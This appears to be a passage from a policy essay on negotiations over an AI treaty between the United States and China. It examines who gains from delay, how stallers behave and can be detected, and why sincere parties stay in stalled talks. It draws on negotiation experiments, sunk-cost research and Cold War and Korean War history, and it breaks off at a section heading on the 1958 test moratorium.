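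The table leaves out AI's contribution to AI research. In the model, the most advanced systems make research ten times as fast as the first ones do with the same computing power, so progress speeds up sharply towards the end. At full speed, a developer takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance between the two milestones and three months to cover the second. By the model's equations, it covers about 1% of the distance in the first month and about 25% in the last. These percentages refer to an artificial scale, but they show why a month's delay may change little early in the talks but could, near the end, let developers build the systems that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Two-year talks that opened at the start of the 18 months would not finish in time.

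The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The paper therefore recommends that a country leaving an AI treaty give four months' notice. This period is meant to give members time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips for a large training run and starts building. At that speed, a party to negotiations could also build a new frontier data centre during a four-month delay in the talks.

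### Who gains from the delay

Finke puts American AI models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to the six-month lag in the model. If both countries race at full speed, the leader's advantage grows in the model because progress accelerates and the leader reaches the fast part earlier. The gap on the model's capability scale starts at about 6% of the distance between the two milestones, but when the leader reaches the second milestone, the follower has covered only about a third of that distance. On these assumptions, Washington would have more to gain from stalling than Beijing.

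Gan's simulated race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and the leader's own systems cause most of those catastrophes. A joint 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, if the first country to finish can then remove the danger from the other's AI.

The follower gains if the talks persuade the leader to hold back alone. In the model, a leader that pauses while its rival continues has 12 months before the rival overtakes it. The follower also gains if it can copy more than the model allows, because theft would give it the progress the leader made during the talks. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, also warns of theft in an interview described by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, and wants laboratories to pause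 work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets.

China's future chip supply is also uncertain. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, links to a report that the developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 suspended new paid subscriptions because it was short of chips. It also links to a report that the Chinese company Meituan trained its LongCat model on domestic chips. Beijing has a reason to wait if Chinese chipmakers can supply many more such chips within a year or two. Otherwise, delay widens the American advantage in computing power.

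Washington and Beijing could therefore each expect to gain on the other from the same delay, Washington because progress is accelerating and Beijing because Chinese chips are improving and American secrets leak. Even if one of them is wrong about this, it could still be right that its own AI will be much stronger by the time the talks end, and that may be enough for it to let them drag on. In Gan's payoffs, each country would then get 1.0 point instead of 2.5.

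### When time helps

Some delays make a better agreement possible, most clearly when the time is used to improve monitoring. Suppose engineers needed an extra year to develop inspection methods that cost half as much. In the main example, the cheaper methods would keep a pause going for about 13 months longer. They would also make a pause possible between two countries with equal computing power, one of them six months behind. The follower in that case could catch up in 4.4 months. For a pause to begin, the original methods require a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months, while the cheaper ones require only 3.45.

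The model leaves out the stronger systems that both countries would build while they waited, so we can't use it to tell whether such a year of delay would be worthwhile. Fearon expected governments to put off serious bargaining until they could enforce a deal, which gives them a reason to develop inspection methods first. But the delay gains them nothing if neither government is paying for that work.

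A threat can also take time to become believable. Gan ran a version of the game with the simulation's own, much higher risks. In this version, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader's threat to restart works. A pause can then hold, but only until month 10.4. When Gan instead assumed that full-speed development was much less dangerous, the pause held for almost no time, because the governments gained too little from it to justify monitoring.

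Governments also learn during talks. Guest thought that even frightened leaders might negotiate more slowly than they could, to find out which safety measures work before committing themselves. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Waiting a year for better evidence would do little harm on his timeline, but on the AI Futures Project's timeline, AI that outperforms experts at everything could arrive during that year.

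Most arguments for buying time, however, support limits rather than longer talks. Kapoor and colleagues write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time" to shape its effects, but talks without limits do not slow it. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the United States and China reach a verified deal that postpones superintelligence to 2040, and researchers spend the decade after the deal working out how to make superintelligence safe.

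Governments can also sign a treaty before they have answered every question about it. One such question is when limits on AI should end, which is hard to settle in advance because nobody yet knows what would count as proof that development is safe. Finke recommends that the treaty impose the limits for a fixed period and set up an organisation to write the conditions for relaxing them during that time.

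## What do stallers do at the table, and can the other side tell?

A government that stalls has to avoid signing while keeping the other side in the talks. Negotiators seldom admit to stalling, so it is hard to compare stallers with sincere parties using historical records. Glozman and colleagues instead ran an experiment, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2015, in which they randomly gave some negotiators a reason to stall.

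### An experiment with 19 negotiations

The researchers recruited 38 students of law, business and cognitive science for a negotiation workshop. In each pair, one student represented a high-tech company that wanted to expand a factory, and the other represented a government ministry. The company asked for a $400 million grant and the freedom to hire from anywhere. The ministry wanted to pay as little as possible and wanted the jobs to go to local people. The pairs negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week. They could also write to each other between sessions, but could sign an agreement only during a session.

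The students earned points rather than money. In ten of the 19 pairs, both sides scored most by agreeing. In the other nine, Glozman and colleagues told the companies that the ministry's negotiator would soon retire and that the successor would offer better terms. These companies scored most if the talks ran to the end without an agreement, and nothing if the ministry broke off and gave the permit to a competitor. The researchers suggested no tactics to these companies and gave every ministry the same instructions.

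Nine of the ten sincere companies reached an agreement, and the tenth walked out. Of the nine stalling companies, two reached an agreement, five stalled until time ran out, and the ministry walked out on the other two. The two groups also behaved differently during the negotiations.

| Behaviour of the company | Stalling | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 33 seconds | 20 seconds |
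| Average time to reply in the last session | 38 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time before the first concrete offer | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Made the first offer without being asked | 33% | 89% |
| Messages about the grant, the hiring rule or other terms | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Appeals to outside constraints | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Grant demanded towards the end | $333 million | $231 million |
| Sent an envoy without authority to sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
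| Statements about cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Cancelled the second session | 1 of 9 | 1 of 10 |

The stalling companies opened with demands no higher than those of the sincere companies. They hardened their positions late, when the ministry had least to gain by leaving, because the value of walking out fell by a point a minute. They did so only on the grant, which was worth more points than the hiring rule. The researchers suggest that one extreme demand seemed enough to block a deal without making the company look stubborn about everything.

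Stalling companies invented some of their obstacles, such as instructions from investors and shareholders that were not in their briefing. Several of those that sent an envoy without authority claimed they had no choice, although the rules let them decide. Three made an early offer, but on terms the rules did not allow, such as a grant of $500 million.

The ministries reacted by asking for more contact. Stalling companies agreed to every request for an extra email exchange but to none for a live chat. Email let them look helpful while they controlled the pace. There were only about nine email requests and three chat requests, so this evidence is only suggestive.

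The researchers expected stallers to cancel the second session more often, but only one did, perhaps because cancelling looked too hostile. They also wrongly expected the ministries to notice the stalling. Asked on a five-point scale whether their partner wanted no agreement at all, ministries gave stalling companies 2.2 and sincere ones 2.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. A ministry that had recognised the stalling should have walked out, since running out of time earned it nothing, but seven of the nine stayed.

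The ministries rated the stallers worse on all 14 questions about feelings and conduct, for example as more frustrating and less professional. But when the researchers combined the answers into three broader scores, the differences were not statistically significant. One student who represented a ministry talked so much that she did not notice her partner was saying almost nothing.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

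With 19 pairs, a few unusual students could shift the averages a lot. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, making one easier to find. Under the stricter two-tailed test, the results for messages about the terms, appeals to constraints, envoys and talk of cooperation would still pass the usual 5% threshold, but those for average reply time, first offers and final demands would not. Since the researchers made more than a dozen comparisons, one of their results could well be due to chance.

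The students also had no parliament, allies or intelligence service to deal with, and a 13-second difference in reply time has no obvious counterpart in exchanges between foreign ministries. The experiment is better evidence of which tactics stallers use without coaching than of how common or visible those tactics are in diplomacy.

*Insincere Negotiations* (Kang, 2018) reports an experiment with 133 negotiations between buyers and sellers, in which some buyers had no intention of reaching a deal. Sincere buyers reached a deal 59% of the time, and insincere buyers 12%. Insincere buyers could stall by rambling, asking irrelevant questions and deflecting. Making sellers suspicious beforehand had no significant effect on how often the two sides reached a deal.

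A failure to agree is weak evidence of stalling, since 41% of the sincere buyers failed too. If 20% of buyers were insincere, a failed negotiation would raise the probability that a particular buyer was insincere to only about 35%. Sincere parties may fail even more often outside the laboratory. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) reviewed the tasks that researchers use to study deadlock and found that they bias negotiators toward agreement.

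### Galin's five stages of delay

Arms talks can last for years, which gives a staller more room than three short sessions. The negotiation scholar Amira Galin divides the use of delay into five stages, which Zhou and van Wyk (2021), in *North Korea's Entrapment and Time Delay Tactics during Nuclear Negotiations*, apply to the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme:

1. Slow the negotiations down as much as possible.
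2. Avoid reaching a final agreement.
3. Prolong the negotiations by diversion.
4. Drag them out until something changes, inside or outside the talks.
5. Exhaust the other side until it is ready to concede.

A party can do several of these things at once, so the list is better read as a set of moves than as a timetable. The moves also don't distinguish stallers from other negotiators. A hard bargainer who wants a treaty will also try to exhaust the other side, but will sign once the other side concedes. Waiting for an outside change comes closest to stalling as such, but it is a motive, which the other side has to infer from conduct.

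### Five ways to keep a text almost finished

In talks over a rolling text, a staller needs the draft to look nearly finished, because the other side has a reason to leave if it is clearly making no progress. Five tactics help create that impression, and each also has an honest use. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

A staller can leave a key term undefined. For example, a draft treaty might cap training at 10^24 FLOP without saying what counts as training. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^23 FLOP on a model's initial training and another 6 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. The developer is 40% over the cap if both count, but 20% under it if only the initial training does. Both governments can announce that they have agreed on the cap, even though they disagree about whether this model would be legal. Sincere negotiators also leave terms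 vague, to put off a quarrel until they have settled the rest. A simple check is to ask the other side whether the treaty would allow a specific case like this one.

Referring a dispute to experts gives it to people who cannot settle it, like the envoys without authority in the experiment. Suppose negotiators ask a technical group whether inspectors can tell from a data centre's power use that it is training a new model. The group spends nine months testing a method on current chips. By then one government has installed a newer type of chip and asks the group to start again.

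Expert groups can also rescue talks. During the Korean War, negotiators stuck on where to draw the armistice line moved from formal sessions to smaller, lower-level meetings in August 1951. *The "Talking War" in Korea*, Min's chapter in *Words of War*, describes these meetings as more relaxed and candid, although many of the same people attended both. The two sides settled the line that November. A referral to experts is more suspicious if they have no deadline, or if their governments will not say what they would do with the answer.

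Linkage makes one agreement depend on settling another dispute. In March 2007, North Korea's delegates walked out of the Six-Party Talks over delays in releasing money frozen at a bank in Macau. In a hypothetical AI case, one government says it will sign a training cap only after the other lifts its export controls on chipmaking machines. The second government replies that export controls belong in the trade talks, which it suspended last year. The two issues may really be connected, since a country gives up less by accepting a cap if it could not buy the chips to exceed it anyway. But a party that adds a new link each time the other side resolves an old one probably does not care about the linked issues themselves.

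Reopening a settled clause undoes progress, and the other side may put up with it to save the rest of the text. For example, two governments might agree on a training cap in the spring, and in the autumn one of them might ask for a higher cap, saying that better algorithms have made the number obsolete. Better algorithms make a cap too loose, which is a reason to lower it, so that government needs another explanation for asking to raise it.

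A new verification demand at the end of talks is hard to refuse in public because it sounds like a call for a stronger treaty. For example, two governments might be a week from signing when one insists that every AI chip carry a tamper-resistant device that no factory yet makes. A government making this demand honestly would also offer a temporary substitute, such as frequent visits by inspectors until factories can supply the devices. A government that is stalling may make the demand to shift blame. *A Theory of Wartime Negotiations*, another chapter of Min's book, cites the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow on leaders who make offers that look reasonable but are designed to be rejected.

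North Korea and China did something similar in February 1952. After almost three months of talks on who should supervise an armistice, they nominated the Soviet Union as one of the neutral countries. Stalin was advising them on the war, and the Americans knew that Soviet pilots were secretly fighting against them. The United Nations Command, which fought for South Korea, rejected the nomination and concluded that its opponents were stalling. North Korea and China answered that the refusal showed the Command did not want a settlement. A quarrel over prisoners of war soon overshadowed the matter.

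### Telling a staller from a hard bargainer

Stallers and sincere negotiators overlapped even on the measures where the experiment found clear differences between them. From the averages and spreads that Glozman and colleagues report, a randomly chosen staller would reply more slowly than a randomly chosen sincere student about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten if reply speed were useless as a sign. Counting messages about the terms works somewhat better, at about eight in ten, but it still gives many wrong answers.

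Parties also commonly reply slowly because they have less need of a deal. Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Fong and Caio Waisman of bargaining over 5.9 million eBay listings. When sellers took twice as long as average to make a counteroffer, the chance of a sale fell by 4.4%, but those who did sell got a slightly better price. When buyers took twice as long, sellers were 5% more likely to accept their counteroffer. A government that answers slowly may likewise be holding out for better terms.

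A delegation can also change its approach during the talks. Min used software to classify how substantive the delegates' statements were in several thousand pages of transcripts from the Korean armistice talks. Both delegations moved back and forth between serious discussion and propaganda. They tended to be more serious when recent fighting had favoured one side and more obstructive when it had been indecisive. The software did not measure what the delegates intended, but the pattern suggests that a judgment about whether a party is stalling can go out of date within weeks.

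Glozman and colleagues recommend treating stalling as a syndrome, in which no single sign proves anything but several together should cause concern. Their list includes late replies, envoys without authority, extreme demands, tiny concessions, and lofty talk of cooperation with no specifics. As with repeated delays, however, several signs are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. Suppose that each of three signs is twice as common among stallers as among sincere parties, and that a government initially sees a 20% chance that its counterpart is stalling. If the signs are unrelated, seeing all three raises that chance to 67%. If one unsolved problem produces all three, it should rise only to 33%.

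People may also be too quick to suspect bad faith. *People Underestimate Others' Honesty in Negotiations* (Garber-Lachish, Moran and colleagues, 2022) found that negotiators overestimate how far greed drives others and underestimate their moral concerns. *Underestimating Honesty in Distributive Negotiations* (2026) likewise proposes that negotiators are more honest than others expect. Both papers concern ordinary bargaining, and stalling between rival states may be different. But in the stalling experiment, ministries suspected sincere companies as well as stallers, rating the sincere ones 3.0 out of 5 for playing for time, while those companies rated themselves only 1.7.

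American courts have long experience with this problem, because labour law forbids employers to merely pretend to bargain with a union. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Hardesty Company, Inc* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit considered a concrete company that had bargained smoothly for several months, then withdrew some of its proposals and asked to freeze wages and abolish overtime, bonuses and the company pension plan. The judges said that such hard bargaining might not be illegal in itself, since the law does not require either side to make concessions.

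The evidence that decided the case came from outside the talks. Supervisors had told workers that the union "would be there one year" and that the company would wait for another vote, when they could remove the union. The Eighth Circuit accepted this as evidence of the company's plan. The closest equivalents for AI would be leaked instructions to negotiators, or chip orders and power contracts that make sense only if no treaty is coming. Ordinary data centre construction is much weaker evidence, because a sincere government will also prepare for the talks to fail. Even with sworn witnesses, the court did not rule until six years after the last bargaining session.

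### Tests that are harder to fake

Statements about cooperation are easy to make, and the stalling students made more than twice as many of them as the sincere students did. A better test of sincerity is to request something that would be easy for a sincere party to give but hard for a staller.

The clearest example is a standstill, a promise not to expand the disputed activity during talks. A government that is stalling in order to build would give up its reason for stalling if it accepted one. American labour law has a similar rule. The concrete company changed its workers' health insurance while still negotiating over it, and the Eighth Circuit treated the change as a breach in itself, whatever the company's intentions. The judges reasoned that an employer who acts alone may leave nothing to negotiate about.

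A government may refuse a standstill in good faith. If its AI developers are seven months behind, it may want a treaty that lets them catch up, and a standstill would freeze the gap. Accepting a standstill proves little if nobody can check compliance, because a staller can promise to stop and then continue in secret. A government that is stalling only to avoid sanctions might accept a standstill and keep to it, although its delay would then do much less harm.

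A standstill also has to cover the activity that makes delay worthwhile. In November 1951 the United Nations Command offered to fix the existing front as the armistice line if the two sides settled everything else within 30 days. Communist forces used the month to strengthen their positions and bring in supplies. In AI talks, a staller could exploit a pause on large training runs in the same way if the pause let both sides go on installing chips.

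Another test is to accept the demand that seems to be blocking the treaty, on condition that the other side signs by a fixed date. A hard bargainer will then have got what it wanted, but a staller will have to produce a new objection, which exposes it. The party using this test must be willing to make the concession. A version that requires less commitment is to ask the other side, before discussing the concession, to state in writing that no other obstacle remains.

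Governments can also propose to sign and carry out the parts they have already settled, such as an exchange of lists of large data centres. A sincere government might still refuse, because it is counting on the settled clauses to win concessions on the open ones. That reason is weaker for an exchange of information that any version of the treaty would require.

Stallers in the student experiment avoided live meetings and officials with the authority to decide, so asking for both would have been a good test. A stalling government can pass it more easily, by sending a minister with full powers and secret orders not to agree. Glozman and colleagues also suggest asking pointed questions and mentioning the damage that deceit does to a reputation. They speculate that deceiving people is stressful and that stallers under pressure may give themselves away, but professional diplomats are probably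 harder to unsettle than students.

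## Why do sincere parties stay in talks that go nowhere?

Most of the ministries in the student experiment stayed with a stalling company because they had not noticed the stalling. Governments sometimes know that talks are stuck and stay anyway, as the members of the Conference on Disarmament did after they recognised the impasse in 2022. One possible reason is escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing effort because of what they have already put in. Several of the best-known experiments on this effect have not held up well. The most useful research for understanding a treaty that is always almost done tests whether people persist because of what they have already put in or because the end looks close.

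### Defending an earlier choice

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to play a company's finance chief. Some students gave $10 million to one of two product lines, learned how both had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between them. The rest made only the second decision, after being told that another executive had made the first. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that product line about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups, in which the first choice had turned out well or been someone else's, gave the line chosen first between $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Staw concluded that people put more money into a failing choice they made themselves because they want to justify it.

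Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the same story to 365 people. Participants put more money into whichever product line had done well, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. The study was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect. However, it left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. That may matter because Staw attributes the whole effect to a need to justify oneself.

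Other attempts have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list earlier studies that found escalation in simulated management decisions but not in marketing ones, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with plans registered in advance, reports partial support for Staw's result. Reviews by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues in 2012 and 2018 cover a long published record of escalation, but null results are less likely to be published, so the record probably makes the effect look more reliable than it is. A leader's wish to vindicate an earlier decision may keep some governments in hopeless talks, but these experiments give little reason to assume that it usually does.

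### What people have already spent

A sunk cost is one that a person can't recover whatever they do next, so it shouldn't affect their next decision, but it often does. Arkes and Blumer (1985) argue in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* that people continue because stopping would mean admitting that they wasted the money.

One experiment tested whether people use something more when they have paid more for it. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre were randomly charged $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discount groups used 3.3. Over the last five, the groups no longer differed significantly. Even the early difference is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-tailed test.

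Another of Arkes and Blumer's results may have a simpler explanation, which is that some people are drawn to the more expensive option. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of these, 54% chose the $100 trip. But when other students imagined winning one of the two trips in a radio contest, 51% chose the $100 trip, although they had spent nothing on either.

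Experiments with real stakes suggest that sunk costs influence a minority of people. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. Most people swapped, but 23% kept the worse ticket. The tendency to overvalue things one owns explained only about a third of this reluctance to swap. Diplomats mostly invest time and effort, for which the evidence is weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that repeated attempts failed to reproduce an earlier finding that mental effort creates a sunk-cost effect, and that researchers now disagree about whether it does.

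If past losses do influence negotiators, prospect theory, a theory of how people judge gains and losses, could explain why. It holds that each additional loss of the same size hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of its size. A government that has lost nothing feels a loss of 44 as 6.6 units of pain. If it has already lost 100, the same loss raises its pain from 10 to 12, an increase of only 2. After two fruitless years of talks, six more months may therefore seem a small loss. Prospect theory also predicts that people especially dislike losses that are certain. Walking out makes the loss of those two years certain, while staying leaves some chance of recovering it.

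### How close the end looks

Arkes and Blumer's most famous question was about an aircraft company that is developing a plane invisible to radar, and whose competitor has just begun selling a faster and cheaper one. They asked whether the company should still spend money on its plane, and varied how much of the work it had already done.

| Situation | Share who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| You run the company, the $10 million project is 90% complete, and finishing it costs $1 million | 85% |
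| You run the company, nothing has begun, and the project costs $1 million | 17% |
| You run the company, nothing has begun, and the project costs $10 million | 17% |
| Another company's $10 million project is 90% complete, and finishing it costs $1 million | 64% |
| Another company has not begun, and the project costs $1 million | 5% |

Unlike the second project, the first is nearly finished, and the company has already spent $9 million on it. Someone who ignored sunk costs might still prefer spending $1 million to finish a $10 million plane over spending $1 million to develop one from scratch. Arkes and Blumer tried to rule out this explanation with the $10 million version, but that version also raised the remaining cost tenfold.

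To separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being close to finishing, researchers have to vary the two independently, for instance by comparing a project that has used most of its budget but is 30% complete with one that has used little and is 90% complete. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland did this in 1993 and concluded that how complete a project was, more than how much it had cost, drove people to keep investing. Their follow-up, *Too Close to Quit* (1998), tested experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. In all three groups, completion strongly affected willingness to invest, and the typical sunk-cost effect did not appear.

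The sunk-cost effect is less certain for time than for money. In *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue*, Dredge, Delgado and colleagues (2018) varied time spent and completion separately and found that neither had a significant effect on people's decisions to continue. Those decisions were still more closely related to how near the end was than to how much time had been spent.

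If people stay because the end seems near, reminding officials that past years of talks are a sunk cost will do little. They need a better estimate of how near the end is, and the share of clauses settled, the usual measure for treaties, is a poor one. Suppose a draft AI treaty has 40 clauses, and negotiators settle 38 in the first year and none in the second. Officials can truthfully describe the text as 95% complete after each year, but at the second year's pace they will never finish. "90% complete" has a clear meaning for a project like the plane, because engineers can list the remaining jobs, but the last two clauses of a treaty may hold most of the disagreement. A staller who keeps the text almost finished takes advantage of this confusion, even if the other side makes no mistake about sunk costs.

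People who have invested in a project may also misjudge its prospects. Arkes and Blumer asked people to estimate the chance that a plane project would succeed financially. The average answer was 41% when the project was 90% complete and 34% when it had not begun. Negotiators who have spent years on a treaty might likewise give their leaders an honest but overly optimistic forecast.

### How each step makes leaving harder

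In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing. Suppose Anna has bid 95 cents and Ben 90. If Ben stops, he loses 90 cents, so he bids a dollar, hoping to break even. Anna would now lose 95 cents by stopping, so she bids $1.05, which would cut her loss to 5 cents if she won. Both are now certain to lose money, yet each still seems likely to lose less by bidding again than by stopping. The psychologist Allan Teger ran experiments with the game and found that bidding often went well past a dollar (*Too Much Invested to Quit*, 1980).

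Anna and Ben may not be reasoning badly about their past bids, since stopping costs more after every bid and neither can know whether the other is about to give up. Their mistake was to start bidding without a limit. Negotiators can get trapped in the same way. Zhou and van Wyk quote the Dutch negotiation scholar Paul Meerts, who defines entrapment as successive decisions that bring a "step by step loss of room for maneuver".

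In AI talks, a government might postpone a domestic law on training runs because a treaty is coming. It might then give the other side a list of its large data centres as a gesture of good faith, and later its president might announce an agreement in principle. Each step may be reasonable, but if the government then left the talks, it would have to explain the failure to voters, start the law again from nothing, and get nothing in return for the list. Some of these consequences lie in the future, so the government would be right to weigh them. But the other side can trap it in the talks by continuing to make them worse without signing anything.

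Once a party has committed itself, the other can also worsen the terms. Arkes and Blumer describe a sales technique called low-balling, in which a dealer gets a customer to agree to buy a car at a discount and then removes the discount. Customers who have already agreed are more willing to buy at the higher price. A government that reopens a settled clause after the other side's leader has announced a deal may be relying on the same reluctance to back out.

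A party can also deliberately sink costs into a project so that others will find it hard to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time they protested, he said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". A government that expects a treaty to be lenient towards existing data centres has a similar reason to build more during the talks.

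Galin, cited by Zhou and van Wyk, points out that delay traps a party only if that party lacks a good alternative. Zhou and van Wyk argue that in the Six-Party Talks, Washington gave in to North Korea's delays to keep the process alive. A party that has spent the talks preparing a fallback, such as a smaller agreement with its allies, has less to lose by leaving.

### Preferring a bad deal to none

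Negotiators can also persist because of agreement bias, the tendency to treat reaching an agreement as success in itself. This bias leads people to accept terms worse than their outside option, and in talks with a staller it could lead them to keep making concessions just to reach a deal. According to Schweinsberg and colleagues, some negotiators value agreement for its own sake, while others fail to take in all the information that should lead them to leave.

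In *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* (2014), Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson gave negotiators tasks in which no deal could satisfy both sides, so the right result was to stop. Teams stopped without a deal more often than individuals. Governments negotiate in teams, which should help, but a delegation whose members all want the treaty may be less likely to stop than one that includes a sceptic.

Part of the bias toward agreement probably comes from the laboratory. Schweinsberg and colleagues found 3,055 words about agreement and 232 about deadlock in more than 175 negotiation exercises. In one widely used exercise, the two sides can share $18 million if they agree, but if they fail, one loses six months and the other loses $12.5 million. Students also know that their professor wants to see deals. Outside the laboratory, people often stop without a deal, as they did in 55% of 25 million negotiations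 on eBay. A diplomat's position is closer to the student's than to the eBay seller's, because a leader who has promised a treaty expects one.

### When staying makes sense

Persisting in something that has failed so far can be reasonable. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be tempted to call a taxi, but Northcraft and Wolf, in an analysis that Arkes and Blumer discuss, point out that each extra minute of waiting makes it more likely that the bus is about to arrive. However, if the company may have cancelled the service, a long wait is also evidence that no bus is coming.

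A sincere government may not know whether talks can succeed. Suppose a treaty would be worth 100 points more to it than leaving, and it loses 8 points with each further round of talks. Another round is worthwhile if the chance of reaching a treaty in that round is above 8%. The government thinks the talks are equally likely to be live, with a 30% chance of a treaty in each round, or stuck, with no chance at all. The chance of a treaty in the first round is therefore 15%. Each failure makes it more likely that the talks are stuck, so the chance for the next round falls to 12.4% after one failure, 9.9% after two and 7.7% after three. The government should try three rounds and leave if all of them fail.

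If the government loses only 2 points per round, it should stay for eight rounds. Diplomats' salaries and flights cost little, but in talks on advanced AI the main loss from another round comes from what the other side builds in the meantime. A standstill would reduce that loss and make patience more sensible, even if the chance of agreement stayed the same.

People also make the opposite mistake and quit too early. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories, but in actual choices the same participants became less willing to continue after investing more. The psychologist Chip Heath argued in 1995 that people set mental budgets and sometimes stop when the budget runs out, even when spending a little more would be worthwhile. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) studied innovation managers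 and found that persisting with a failing project affects later decisions differently from dropping a promising one too soon.

Negotiations can also fail even when both sides want a deal. Schweinsberg and colleagues asked people about their latest negotiation that had ended without agreement. Neither party wanted 44% of these failures, one party wanted 39%, and both wanted 17%. These are people's own accounts, and few can have known for certain what the other side wanted. Still, if governments had to leave at the first sign of deadlock, they would miss some treaties that they could have reached by continuing to talk.

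### Do governments behave like students and managers?

Politicians use sunk costs as an argument for continuing. When the US Senate debated the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, in November 1981, Senator Denton called it "unconscionable" to end a project that had already taken $1.1 billion. Arkes and Blumer concede that the senators may have had other motives, but infer that they expected the argument to persuade. A minister could make the same argument about treaty talks that have lasted five years.

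Governments may be either less or more likely than a student playing a finance chief to persist with a failing choice. Elections and promotions replace the people who made the first decision, and several ministries usually have a say, which should weaken any wish to justify the past. But a leader who abandons a treaty has to do it in public, and opponents will call it a defeat. Governments also gain from talks in ways the laboratory experiment leaves out, such as information about the rival and protection from blame. An observer who sees a government stay in stalled talks therefore can't tell whether it has escalated its commitment, has become trapped, or is privately content for the talks to continue.

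The finding about nearness to completion seems the safest to apply to treaty talks. It held for bank managers as well as students, and it does not depend on any single official feeling responsible. But even the bank managers only said what they would do in a hypothetical case, and no randomized experiment has tested the effect on governments negotiating treaties.

### What helps people stop

Knowing about sunk costs does not seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 students who had covered sunk costs in an economics course that term. A third of them chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among students who had never studied economics.

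A more promising remedy is to set a limit before there is anything to lose. Someone who enters the dollar auction resolved never to bid above 20 cents can lose at most 20 cents. In treaty talks, a government could set a deadline, or it could decide to leave after a certain number of rounds without progress on the hardest clause. The second kind of limit would keep it from leaving talks that are progressing slowly. Heath's work on budgets suggests that people may obey a limit even after the facts that justified it have changed, so the government could write down in advance which facts would justify an extension.

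Handing the decision to somebody new is often recommended, but the evidence for it is uneven. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested it in a working organisation and found that separating the first decision from later ones reduced escalation under some conditions. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists a two-experiment study of the same remedy by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. Newcomers can also feel bound by other people's commitments. Białek and colleagues describe research by Christopher Olivola in which people kept eating a bland cake because somebody else had worked to bake it. In the aircraft example, 64% of students would still finish the plane when the company was not theirs, compared with 85% when it was. A new negotiator also needs time to learn the file, and that delay helps a party that is stalling.

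Simonson and Staw reported that people are less likely to increase their commitment to a failing course of action when they are held accountable for how they decide instead of for the outcome. Researchers repeated the experiment in 2021 as closely as they could, then again with a stronger version of the treatment. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as failed.

Leaving may also be easier if officials have a specific alternative, such as a smaller agreement. But Arkes and Blumer found that an alternative can look wasteful if it resembles what people already have. They asked students to imagine running a printing firm and decide whether to buy a bankrupt rival's excellent press for $10,000. When the firm had just spent $200,000 on trucks, 77% said yes, but when it had just spent the money on another press, only 53% did. Officials might likewise resist a smaller AI agreement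 with verified limits on data centres because signing it would make years of work on the larger treaty look pointless.

To keep the time and work already invested from swaying the decision, a government could ask officials who have taken no part in the talks whether to stay or leave. It would tell them which disputes remain, how fast the parties have been settling them and what the rival is building, but not how many years the talks have lasted or what share of the text the parties have settled.

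## Did the United States and the Soviet Union build weapons under cover of talks?

The United States and the Soviet Union both developed weapons while they negotiated during the Cold War. The strongest evidence that either of them designed its proposals to protect a weapon comes from American records about missiles with several warheads. A government deciding whether to stay in slow talks has to guess what its rival is building in the meantime. Historians can now check some of the guesses the two countries made, because many American records and some Soviet ones are open.

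### The test moratorium of 1958

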